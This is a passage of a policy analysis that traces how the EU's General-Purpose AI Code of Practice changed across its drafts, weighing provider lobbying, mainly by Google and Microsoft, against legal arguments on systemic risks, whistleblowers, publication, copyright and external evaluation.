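Others besides companies probably used private channels too. In May 2025, MLex reported informal bilateral discussions with the chairs amid a dispute between the Commission's and Parliament's legal experts over how the Code treated fundamental rights.

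Some civil society groups had given up by then. Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the Code to address deepfakes and propaganda, withdrew before the end of April. Others feared that leaving would weaken the Code further. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying allowed officials to "rubber stamp" the process, but that even the minimum requirements might be dropped without civil society.

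The most favourable outside assessment came from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) concluded that the Commission had "for the most part, skilfully managed" an inclusive process. Working-group experts told them that transparency was good at first but declined around the third draft. They recommended official rules for drafting future codes, with more transparency and fairer representation. Their assessment is more useful than a general finding of fairness or capture because it distinguishes the documented early rounds from the last months, when outsiders had the least access and the text was closest to final.

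The chairs have explained only in general terms how they used the feedback they received. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they called it "insightful and instructive" and said they also drew on the experience of providers and working-group members. Their confidentiality declaration limits what more they can say before July 2030.

### Access and the wording

Access gave providers an opportunity to influence the Code, but it does not show whether they succeeded. Some of the best-documented company requests were made outside the workshops. In lobby papers sent to member governments, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for the chairs to make checks for large-scale illegal discrimination optional. The third draft made them optional, but minutes of the provider workshops might not mention the request.

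Participants who had no workshop could also win changes. CSIS found that the second draft made concessions to providers on external evaluation, but also required them to document how they had acquired the rights to their training data, as rightsholders wanted. At that point rightsholders could take part only through the plenary, the working groups and written comments.

The AI Office promised only "high-level" minutes of the workshops and held the discussions under Chatham House rules, which forbid participants to reveal who said what. Even if it had distributed the minutes as promised, they would probably not have linked arguments to companies, and they might not have shown whether providers used a workshop to seek a technical correction or weaker wording.

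## What changed across the four drafts of the EU Code

The drafts of the Code are public, unlike the minutes of the provider workshops, so readers can see how each duty changed between versions even when outsiders don't know who asked for the change. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out in November, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in December, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025 and the final text in July.

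| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, with discrimination now optional | The same four, plus a search for others across five types of risk, one of them fundamental rights |
| Performance indicators | Planned for later drafts | More than 30, marked as preliminary | None | None |
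| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and "appropriate" protection | A list of duties from EU law, with six indicators | A separate promise not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture |
| Publication | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | The same, but model cards can replace reports | Information "where necessary" | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |
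| Copyright: datasets from others | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, assurances and sample checks | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate measure |
| Copyright: newer opt-out signals on websites | "Best efforts" to respect them | "Best efforts" | "Best efforts" | A firm commitment |

In the second draft, the chairs added notes explaining what they had changed and often whose comments had prompted it. These notes are the best evidence in this comparison of why the wording changed. The final text has none, so readers have to infer the reasons for the last round of changes from the wording and from what people had asked for beforehand.

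Providers' main legal objection was that the drafts demanded more than the AI Act does. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft welcomed several improvements but still complained of provisions "beyond AI Act requirements". The objection deserves attention because a code that spells out a law should not add new duties, but it is much stronger on some subjects than on others.

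### The list of systemic risks

A company must analyse each risk on the Code's compulsory list, decide how much of it is acceptable, add safeguards where needed and report to the AI Office. It must do the same for other risks only if it adds them.

The first draft listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Companies could add others, such as large-scale violations of privacy. The chairs left open how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with intimate images made without consent.

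The second draft listed five risks under the words "Signatories commit to treating the following as systemic risks". The list was shorter but included mostly the same risks, because the chairs had moved automated AI research into a broader entry on loss of human oversight. Discrimination stayed on the list as "Risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination", an entry the chairs had narrowed to exclude deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. They also added a second list of risks, including violations of privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which companies "commit to considering" when they look for further systemic risks. A company therefore had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as systemic, but could set aside the other risks to rights after considering them.

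Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for discrimination to become optional too. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to an appendix titled "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". The same appendix listed risks to privacy and children, and "potential consideration" was weaker than the earlier commitment to consider them.

### The dispute over what counts as systemic

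Two letters to the Commission followed in March 2025. Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote that they had never intended to make checks for risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They came from four political groups in the European Parliament and from the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states. They asked the Commission to reject the Code if necessary. The chairs had presented their work to a parliamentary working group on 11 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The second draft, published eight days later, still had discrimination on the compulsory list.

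The other letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), came from 16 organisations and individuals, including the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the European Writers' Council. They wanted fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the main list. They warned that an optional list would also weaken external evaluation, because outside assessors would examine only the risks the company had chosen.

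Much of the dispute was about the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), such a risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Defenders of the third draft relied on the first condition, arguing that discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models because small and outdated ones can discriminate too.

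The negotiators replied that a model's capabilities help determine whether it falls under the stricter rules. They argued that once it does, its provider must assess every kind of harm in the definition. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Both readings have support in the Act. The definition applies the word "specific" to the risk, not the model, which favours the narrow reading. But recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models could pose. The negotiators' account of what they meant also gives some support to the broad reading, though a court would look first at the text.

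The chairs' earlier judgment counts against the legal explanation for the change. In the second draft, they published the considerations they had used to choose the compulsory risks, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether providers could assess it at the model level. In December they evidently thought discrimination fitted these considerations well enough, and the definition did not change in the following 12 weeks. They may have changed their minds, since they had warned that nothing in the draft was settled.

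In a box in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines rather than in the Code, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that never sign the Code as for those that do. That would have been a good reason to remove the whole list, but it does not explain why discrimination was the only risk to leave the compulsory part.

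The chairs also gave a practical reason. In their explainer, as quoted in the joint letter, they said they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using the kind of safety framework many companies already had. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer aimed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the chairs fitted the list to existing frameworks, companies influenced it before any of them sent a lobby paper, much as company policies had supplied the idea of thresholds for the Seoul commitments.

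Another argument for the third draft was that discrimination arises mainly in finished products, so the firms that build them should deal with it. The signatories replied that how a developer trains and adjusts a model also affects such risks, and that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had already listed hazards for general-purpose models. The reply is persuasive for bias that comes from training data, because such bias can reach every product built on a model, and the firms that build those products usually cannot retrain the model.

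The evidence that Google and Microsoft influenced the change is fairly strong. They must have made their request before the third draft, because that draft already granted it. The wording moved in the direction they wanted, and the people who wanted the opposite are known. But the narrow legal reading could have led the chairs to the same result. The chairs had also received 336 written submissions on the second draft, and other participants may have made the same request. The evidence shows only that the third draft gave the two companies what they had asked for, and that there was a legal argument for it in the Act.

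Whatever its cause, the change weakened the Code because it made a duty optional without giving companies a better way to find large-scale harm to people's rights.

### How far the final text reversed the change

In the final safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues combine a fixed list of risks with a search for others. Appendix 1.4 names the four risks that every signatory must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this list.

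The search works in three steps:

1. The company lists risks that its model could pose, working from the five types in Appendix 1.1: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The essential characteristics of a systemic risk are that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model.
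3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic. These go through the same process as the four fixed ones.

Suppose banks in several countries use a new model to assess loan applications, and the model marks down applicants whose names suggest an immigrant background. Under the second draft, its developer would have had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk from the start. Under the third draft, it could have ignored discrimination. Under the final text, it must consider discrimination and will find it hard to deny that the harm is significant and can spread. But it can still drop the risk at the third step by arguing that older models show the same bias, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

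The final text therefore still has the narrow legal reading, but a company must now apply it to a particular model and reach a decision. It must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. This makes the duty stronger than in the third draft but weaker than in the second.

The letters from the negotiators and civil society meet the same tests as the companies' request. They came before the final text, the wording moved closer to what they proposed, and Google and Microsoft had wanted the opposite. There is also a similar alternative explanation. Lawyers for the Commission and Parliament were arguing over fundamental rights in May, and Parliament's lawyers may have had more effect than either letter.

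### Performance indicators

A performance indicator measures whether a company is keeping a commitment. The chairs promised indicators in the first draft and supplied them in the second, including 16 in the copyright section. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from seven of those 16.

The indicators varied in usefulness. One was that companies publish their model reports within five days of a model's release, which anybody could have checked. Another was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The target was 100%, which a company could have met by setting every level far too high.

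In the third draft the chairs removed all the indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final text. They said they had instead "sharpened" the duties to report to the AI Office. They also moved some features of the copyright indicators into the measures, such as the requirement to describe the copyright policy in a single document.

Article 56 of the Act allowed the chairs to include indicators but did not require them to, so the objection that the Code went beyond the Act does not explain this change.

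Some figures returned in the final text as firm duties. Under the second draft, a company that had confirmed its model's part in a serious incident had to report it "without undue delay" and keep its records for at least 12 months. The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, gives the company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, and requires it to keep the records for at least five years. These deadlines are stronger than an indicator that the chairs had called preliminary.

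Other indicators disappeared without a replacement. Companies no longer have to document which piracy sites their crawlers avoid or how quickly they respond to whistleblowers, and the deadlines for publishing reports are gone. Losing these indicators diluted the Code, because others could have used them to check a company's conduct. Dropping the percentage targets was a technical correction, since they rewarded paperwork.

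It is harder to say who wanted the indicators removed. The chairs described the third draft as an effort to streamline and simplify the Code, and did not name anyone who had asked for this change. Industry generally wanted a less detailed text, but that is not evidence of a specific request to remove the indicators. The joint letter, civil society's best-known protest, did not mention indicators, so it put no pressure on the chairs to restore them.

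### Protection for whistleblowers

The first draft required companies to set up reporting channels and protect people who used them. It also required them to tell staff about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if the Office opened one. In the second draft, the chairs added the main duties from the EU's whistleblower directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. They said "a variety of stakeholders" had asked for this. The full commitment applied to companies with more than 50 employees.

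The third draft replaced the list with a shorter commitment. Companies would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. They would also remind workers of the mailbox once a year, if it existed.

The final text no longer includes this commitment. Companies must promote "a healthy risk culture", and Samwald and colleagues list seven examples of what might indicate one. The last is that a company does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

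Employees lost little when the drafters removed the duties copied from the directive, because under Article 87 of the AI Act the directive applies to reports of infringements whether or not a company signs the Code. Leaving out a partial summary of the directive was a reasonable technical correction.

The promise in the third draft went further than Article 87, which refers only to infringements, because it also covered information about dangers. An engineer might discover that a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent and tell the AI Office, although the company has not yet broken any rule. The third draft clearly protected that engineer from retaliation by a signatory, whereas Article 87 offers less certain protection.

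The final wording is broader in some ways. It covers anyone who learned of the risk through work for the company, and it names legal action and negative evaluations as forms of retaliation. But the change from a commitment to an example diluted the text, because a company could argue that it has a healthy risk culture on other grounds.

A lawyer could defend the change on the grounds that Article 55 does not mention whistleblowers. But the article obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and an employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator about a risk that the company has missed or hidden. The chairs did not explain the change and the joint letter did not address whistleblowing, so there is no good basis for attributing the change to a company.

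### What companies must publish

The first draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. In a note to the second draft, the chairs confirmed that they had revised this because companies found the duty to publish model reports "overly burdensome" and thought it went beyond the Act's requirements.

The concession was smaller than the note suggests. The chairs said they had eased the duty by letting companies remove sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was minimal, but the first draft already allowed such removals where disclosure would do disproportionate commercial harm. The chairs did ease the duty by letting companies instead publish model cards, the shorter descriptions that many of them already released with new models. They also made the duty more specific by adding the five-day indicator for publication.

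Companies gained more in the next two versions. Under the third draft, they had to publish information only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the final text, they publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, again only "if and insofar as necessary". They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

The providers' legal argument is strongest on publication. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it does not require them to publish risk assessments. The chairs originally wanted publication so that outside researchers could help assess risks while the science was still new. The final text requires publication only where it serves that purpose. This ties the duty more closely to the Act, so this part of the change was a legitimate correction.

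The correction has a drawback, because the company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. A researcher who thinks a summary is needed can complain to the AI Office, but has no report to use as evidence. The final duty is also weaker than the promise several signatories made at Seoul to publish their safety frameworks without first asking whether it was necessary.

The AI Office receives the full model reports, but later than the chairs first planned. The first draft had companies send them before placing a model on the market. Providers feared this implied that they needed official approval, so the chairs moved the deadline to the moment of release. The chairs called this a clarification, but it was a change of substance, because officials lost the chance to read a report and raise concerns before the public could use the model. In the final text, a company acting in good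 faith can send the full report up to 15 working days after release, as long as it supplies an interim version without delay.

Article 55 does not give the AI Office a right to approve models before release, so the providers' worry had a legal basis. The second draft only encouraged companies to send reports two weeks early. The chairs could have answered the objection and preserved the advance warning by keeping the earlier deadline and stating that companies did not need to wait for a reply.

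### Copyright

The first draft was mostly an outline, but copyright was one of the few subjects with detailed rules, as Communia's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) observed. EU law allows companies to copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. *Article 53* requires a copyright policy that covers these opt-outs.

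The duties for datasets that a company obtains from others became much weaker. The first draft asked for "a reasonable copyright due diligence" before a company signed a contract for a dataset. In the second draft, the chairs made this more demanding by requiring the company to seek assurances about the data's copyright status and lawful access to it, and to examine whether those assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, the company would have to assess the dataset itself, using random samples.

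The copyright section of the third draft replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and only about whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough to meet this requirement.

The word "reasonable" had been there from the beginning, so the description of the effort required matters less than the narrowing of what companies had to check. Under the narrower check, a dataset full of pirated novels could pass if the pirate site's robots.txt file allowed crawlers. The final copyright chapter has no separate measure on datasets that companies get from others. Copyright law still applies to those datasets, but the Code no longer specifies what companies should check.

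The rules on a company's own crawling became firmer. Rightsholders can opt out by means other than robots.txt, such as data attached to an image file. The three earlier drafts called for "best efforts" to respect such signals, while the final text commits companies to identifying and complying with them. This commitment covers only signals that standards bodies have adopted or that are workable and already widely used, so a new format may not be covered.

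The rule on piracy sites changed in a similar way. Under the first draft, companies were to take "reasonable measures" to keep their crawlers away from pirated sources in general. The third draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to avoid sites that courts or public authorities in Europe had recognised as piracy sites. Under the final text, companies must exclude sites that those bodies have recognised as persistent infringers. The scope is narrower than in the first draft, but the duty is stricter and easier to check. This was mainly a technical correction, because a company can follow an official list more reliably than it can judge the legality of every site. The weakness is that the rule does not cover a new piracy site until a court or public authority has recognised it as a persistent infringer.

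Companies had little basis for objecting that the firmer wording on opt-outs went beyond the Act. Article 53 requires a policy to "identify and comply with" opt-outs and does not mention best efforts, so the earlier drafts had required less than the Act on this point.

The chairs also weakened one smaller copyright provision and strengthened another. The second draft committed companies to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, but from the third draft onwards the chairs only encouraged them to do so. The first draft encouraged companies to accept complaints from rightsholders, the second made this a commitment for all but small and medium-sized companies, and the third extended it to them as well. The subject of the complaints also changed, from the unauthorised use of particular works to breaches of the Code's copyright commitments.

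The chairs' only explanation for the copyright changes in the third draft was that they made the section simpler and clearer. Rightsholders stood to gain from the firmer rules on crawling, and developers from the removal of the checks on datasets. The changes are consistent with a compromise between the two groups, but the chairs' introduction does not show that anyone made one, and the joint letter of March did not discuss copyright.

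## One company's requests set against the final Code

Comparing the drafts shows which duties changed, and a company's list of requests also shows what it wanted and did not get. Microsoft set out its requests on the third draft in a five-page paper. According to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025. That was nine days after the chairs' survey on the third draft closed and three months before the final Code came out.

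### Sixteen requests and their results

Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* contains 15 suggested amendments, and its summary adds a request on copyright. In the table, "adopted" means the final text does what Microsoft asked, and "partly adopted" means it moved partway toward the request. The last column classifies the change Microsoft wanted, whether or not it was adopted.

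| Microsoft's request | Third draft | Final Code | Result | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a model's architecture by its key effects | Detailed description, including departures from standard designs | Detailed description, without that phrase | Partly adopted | Both |
| Give amounts of data as ranges | At least two significant figures | Not compared | Not counted | Dilution |
| Drop the methods and models used to make synthetic data | Description required | Not compared | Not counted | Dilution |
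| Drop the computation used to run the model | Benchmark figure required | Still reported | Rejected | Both |
| Narrow the account of how the provider deals with harmful and personal data | Methods, "if any" | Not compared | Not counted | Dilution |
| Revise the rule on copyright opt-outs | "Best efforts" on signals other than robots.txt | Firm duty on those signals | Rejected | Unclear |
| Merge overlapping safety commitments | 16 commitments | 10 commitments | Partly adopted | Correction |
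| Make external evaluation optional | Required before release, with exceptions | Required before release, with exceptions | Rejected | Dilution |
| Loosen the rules on outside evaluators' access and qualifications | Access could extend to a model's full weights | Access to technical details "as appropriate" | Partly adopted | Both |
| Remove the early assessment of each model | Due four weeks after notification | Gone, with parts moved elsewhere | Adopted | Both |
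| Make internal evaluators' qualifications optional | Several team members must meet one of three criteria | Similar criteria, now "indicative" | Adopted | Correction |
| Make it optional to consider the products built on a model | Evaluations must take them into account | Evaluations must match the expected use | Partly adopted | Dilution |
| Take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list | Compulsory | Compulsory | Rejected | Dilution |
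| Avoid compulsory methods of monitoring after release | Two specific duties | One duty and one example | Partly adopted | Both |
| Test only in languages the provider claims to support | "Best efforts" on major European languages, as an example | No clause on languages | Adopted | Both |
| Make reports of near misses voluntary | "Any known near-misses" before a serious incident | Patterns linked to the incident, such as near-miss data | Partly adopted | Dilution |

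The chairs adopted three of the 13 requests counted, partly adopted six and rejected four. The count leaves out three requests about fields in the model documentation form. The chairs fully adopted none of the requests that would only have weakened a duty. That result depends on how the requests are classified, and someone who saw the removal of the early assessment as only weakening a duty would reach a different one.

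The totals are a poor measure of what Microsoft gained. They give a clause on languages the same weight as independent testing, and "partly adopted" covers both real concessions and small wording changes. They also leave out what companies had won before April. The third draft had already made checks for discrimination optional, so Microsoft had no need to ask for that again.

The totals also do not show that Microsoft caused any of the changes. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs reported similar complaints from many participants, particularly providers, and promised further simplification. Some of the changes Microsoft asked for in April were therefore probably already under way. The clearest example is the merging of overlapping commitments, which was a technical correction because describing the same work twice does not improve safety.

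### External evaluation

The most far-reaching request was to make external evaluation voluntary. The chairs had wanted external testing from the start. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft's call for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and notes that the AI Act does not yet provide for such audits.

Microsoft made the same legal point and read recital 114 as letting providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. The chairs cited that recital as part of the legal basis for making external evaluation compulsory. What is "appropriate" could depend on the provider's preference or on how dangerous the model is, so the recital does not settle which reading is right.

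Under Microsoft's version, the Code would have encouraged external evaluation before release only if three conditions were all met:

- The model posed additional risks compared with existing ones.
- The provider lacked the expertise to assess them.
- The provider could find qualified assessors.

The first and last conditions resemble the final Code's two exceptions, which cover a model similar to one shown to be safe and a provider that searches but finds nobody qualified. Both exceptions were already in the third draft, so they cannot have been a response to Microsoft's paper.

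The condition about expertise was new and would have changed the most. Making external evaluation optional on these terms would have diluted the Code. The largest developers employ their own evaluation specialists and would seldom have met the condition, so the Code would rarely even have encouraged them to bring in an outsider. The condition also overlooks independence, which is one purpose of external evaluation. A company's own team may be highly skilled, but if the company wants to release the model next month, the team has a reason to read an ambiguous result favourably.

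Microsoft had a stronger case when it said that there were few qualified assessors. The chairs had already heard this concern, and in the third draft they delayed the duty until 2 November 2025 and confirmed that providers could refuse evaluators who would not protect trade secrets. In the final safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues kept the protection for trade secrets but dropped the delay. They also gave a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search for evaluators, whereas the third draft had suggested at least two weeks.

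The final Code widened one of the exceptions. In the third draft, a model counted as similarly safe only if its scores on the relevant tests were no higher than the older model's. The final text lets a company disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The company first judges whether an increase meets that standard, but it must justify its judgment to the AI Office.

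The duty to let outsiders study a model after release became stricter in some ways and looser in another. The third draft required a research programme with free credits for using the model. The final text requires free access for an "adequate number" of independent evaluators. Where available, this access must include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. But the final text exempts models that are similarly safe to an older one, which the third draft did not do for study after release.

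Microsoft also wanted more freedom over how outsiders take part. Under the third draft, evaluators were to get "white-box" access where necessary, meaning they could inspect a model's full weights and internal workings. The final text no longer uses the term or mentions weights in this passage, but it still lists internal signals such as activations and gradients, "as appropriate". Caution was justified because each additional person with access to the weights makes theft easier, but the third draft had already addressed that risk, since companies were to give the lowest level of access that allowed a rigorous evaluation.

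Microsoft's alternatives included bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) and outside contributions to tests run by the company. These are useful additions, but replacing deep access with them would have weakened the duty. A bug bounty finds individual faults and does not systematically measure what a model can do.

Microsoft also objected to fixed qualifications for outside evaluators. The third draft referred to its detailed criteria for internal teams. The criteria in the final text are "significant domain expertise", technical skill and experience, appropriate information security and a promise of confidentiality. These keep out unqualified evaluators without favouring one type of career.

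### The early assessment of each model

Companies must notify the Commission when a model has passed, or will pass, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The third draft gave them four weeks after notifying to send the AI Office an assessment of the model. The assessment had to describe how they intended to develop the model, what capabilities they expected, which risks they had identified and how they planned to deal with them. They also had to say whether serious risks could arise during development, before anyone outside the company used the model.

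Microsoft asked the chairs to delete this measure and move the useful parts elsewhere. It argued that most assessments would be due before training was complete, so they would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture" of the model's reliability. It said the report due at release would contain better information.

The chairs did what Microsoft asked. The final text requires a company to have confirmed its general safety framework within four weeks of notification, but no longer requires a separate assessment of the model. The framework now includes forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The report due at release includes a high-level description of how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ.

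Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 March and releases the model on 1 September. Under the third draft, the AI Office would have received an assessment of that model by 29 March. It could also have received updates before September if significant risks arose during development and the circumstances changed materially. Under the final text, the AI Office must receive the company's framework, but may not get a report on the model until September. It may have some earlier information if the company described its plans in a report on a previous model, but a company releasing its first such model would have no earlier report.

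Microsoft was right that an assessment in March is a poor guide to how safe the finished model will be, so moving those parts to the later report was a technical correction. But the assessment was also meant to check whether the company could handle the model safely while building it. The third draft's examples of problems were security too weak for the model's expected capabilities and a model able to copy itself out of the company's systems. Removing this part diluted the Code, because a report in September cannot help the AI Office notice weak security in March.

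The chairs were already partly open to the change and probably did not make it for Microsoft alone. In the notes to the third draft, they said that stakeholders, "in particular providers", had complained about paperwork in an earlier version of these assessments. They also expected to refine this commitment further in the next draft.

### Evaluators' qualifications and the languages of tests

Microsoft said the qualifications for internal evaluation teams were too prescriptive and gave a PhD as its example. The third draft called for several team members who each met at least one of three criteria: relevant research or engineering experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. A PhD was one way to show research or engineering experience, but it was not required.

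The final text keeps similar criteria but calls them "indicative". Teams must still combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. The change was mainly a technical correction, because someone with two years of professional experience breaking into computer systems may be better at testing a model for cyber-attacks than someone with a doctorate. A small drawback is that the new standard is harder for an official to check against a list of names and careers.

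The request on languages was less convincing. The third draft's examples of good practice included making "best efforts" to test multilingual models in all major European languages and in any others the model supports. Microsoft wanted to limit this to languages the provider claims to support, because suitable tests do not exist for many languages. The lack of tests is a real obstacle, and a poor translation of an English test is of little use to a company.

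A better correction would have covered the languages in which the model works well enough to be dangerous, rather than those its provider claims it supports. A model can give dangerous advice in Romanian even if its provider advertises only English and French, and someone trying to get around its safeguards has good reason to try Romanian. The Frontier Model Forum has since reported emerging evidence that safety measures can work less well outside English.

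The final safety chapter has no clause on languages, which goes further than Microsoft asked. Evaluations must still match how people are expected to use the model, and the AI Office could argue that this includes the languages they use. But a company that tests only in English no longer has to justify that choice against a specific passage in the Code.

### Near misses and monitoring after release

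A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The third draft required companies to include near misses only when they reported a serious incident, and only earlier ones that they knew of and that were similar to it. Microsoft wanted this to be voluntary, arguing that the scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers in May, after two similar attempts failed in March. Under the third draft, the company would have had to mention the March attempts if it knew of them. If the May attack had also failed, this duty would not have applied to any of the three attempts.

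The legal objection is therefore weak. The duty covers relevant information about serious incidents, and two failed attempts by the same method are relevant to explaining a successful one. They may also show that the company had a warning and did not act on it. Making such information voluntary would have diluted the duty, because the companies with the most embarrassing warnings would have had the least reason to share them.

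Commitment 9 of the final text still covers near misses, but in a softer form. Companies must report "any patterns detected during post-market monitoring" that they can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. This may leave out an isolated near miss. The chairs also added a definition of near misses, which partly answers Microsoft's complaint about scope.

Elsewhere, the final text gives near misses a larger role, listing them among the events that can require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. Microsoft wanted companies to report serious incidents only after confirming that their model was involved, but the final text requires a report when they suspect this "with reasonable likelihood".

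Microsoft had more success with the rules on monitoring models after release. It objected in particular to a duty to collect information about users who broke a model's terms of use and caused serious incidents, which the final Code includes only as an example of a suitable method. It also objected to a duty to monitor the model inside the company's own products, but that duty remains compulsory.

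This division is sensible. A company that lets people download a model may be unable to tell who breaks its terms, so flexibility about the method is a technical correction. But a company can see how its model behaves in its own chatbot, and dropping the duty to do so would have removed one of the best sources of information about risks. The Act's separate rules for finished products do not replace that duty, because a provider needs the information to decide whether the model itself is still safe.

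### Harmful manipulation and the products built on a model

Microsoft wanted the Code to keep risks from models apart from risks in finished products, which the Act regulates separately. For that reason, it asked the chairs to make harmful manipulation an optional risk. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on how a product uses a model, is hard to measure in the model alone and is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act already bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques.

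The ban applies to what a product does, whereas under the Code a developer is expected to find out before release whether its model is unusually good at persuading or deceiving people. Researchers can study this in the model itself, for example by letting it talk to volunteers and measuring how far their opinions move. Making the risk optional would also have let companies leave it out of external evaluation, as civil society groups had warned in March, so the request amounted to diluting the Code.

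Microsoft's criticism of the definition had merit. The third draft used the Commission's guidelines on banned products as a guide to whether a model posed this risk, which blurred the distinction between the rules on banned products and the rules on models. The chairs kept the duty but fixed the part that was hard to apply to a model. The final definition drops the reference to the guidelines and focuses on whether a model significantly enhances "capabilities for persuasion, deception, and personalised targeting". It covers people's beliefs as well as their behaviour.

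Critics of compulsory checks for discrimination had used much the same arguments about finished products and advanced capabilities. The chairs removed discrimination from the compulsory list but kept manipulation, so the arguments alone cannot explain their decisions. They may have thought that manipulation increases more clearly as models become more capable.

Microsoft also asked to make it optional to consider how other software uses a model. Its paper cites the measure on external evaluation, but the description fits Measure II.4.7, which required evaluations to take account of the products a company could reasonably expect its model to be built into.

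The context matters because a model can do more with tools. A model that can only answer questions may describe how to attack a website, but with a browser and permission to run programs, it may be able to carry out the attack. Testing it without those tools would underestimate the danger. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators check for safety without certifying every car. The comparison supports having duties for models, but an engine test is also of little use unless it reflects how people drive.

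The final text requires companies to evaluate models as they are expected to be used, with equivalent tools. The third draft required some companies to make their best efforts to get information about finished products from the firms that use their models. The final text drops that duty, and a recital only recognises that such cooperation is important. This modest concession spares companies from pursuing customers who may not want to answer. Microsoft's full request would have gone much further and let companies test models in unrealistically limited conditions.

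### The model documentation form

The form collects the basic facts about a model, such as its size, training data and energy use. Some of the information is for firms that build on the model and some is for authorities. In both the third draft and the final *Model Documentation Form*, authorities receive their part only on request and have to explain why they need it. The third draft also required them to protect trade secrets.

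These safeguards weaken Microsoft's main argument that several fields endangered trade secrets without helping regulators. The law firm Freshfields found that the final transparency chapter puts more emphasis on protecting confidential information. Protecting the information answers the concern better than removing the fields, because the authorities can still get the facts.

Microsoft described the required figures for training data as exact, but the third draft asked for only two significant figures. Even that precision can be useful. By a common rule of thumb, training a text model takes about six operations for each parameter (another word for a weight) and each token (a piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 73 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. If the developer gave only a range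 of 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the estimate would run from 4.4 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. An official could not use that estimate to check whether the developer's own figure for operations put the model on the right side of the threshold. A narrow range would do little harm, but Microsoft did not say how narrow it should be.

Microsoft also read the form as stricter than it was in its request on harmful and personal data. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked for a description of "any methods implemented", followed by "if any", so a company without such methods could say so. Microsoft wanted to limit the description to cases where detection is technically feasible and the law is clear, such as child sexual abuse material. That change would have hidden from regulators which companies make no attempt to deal with personal data.

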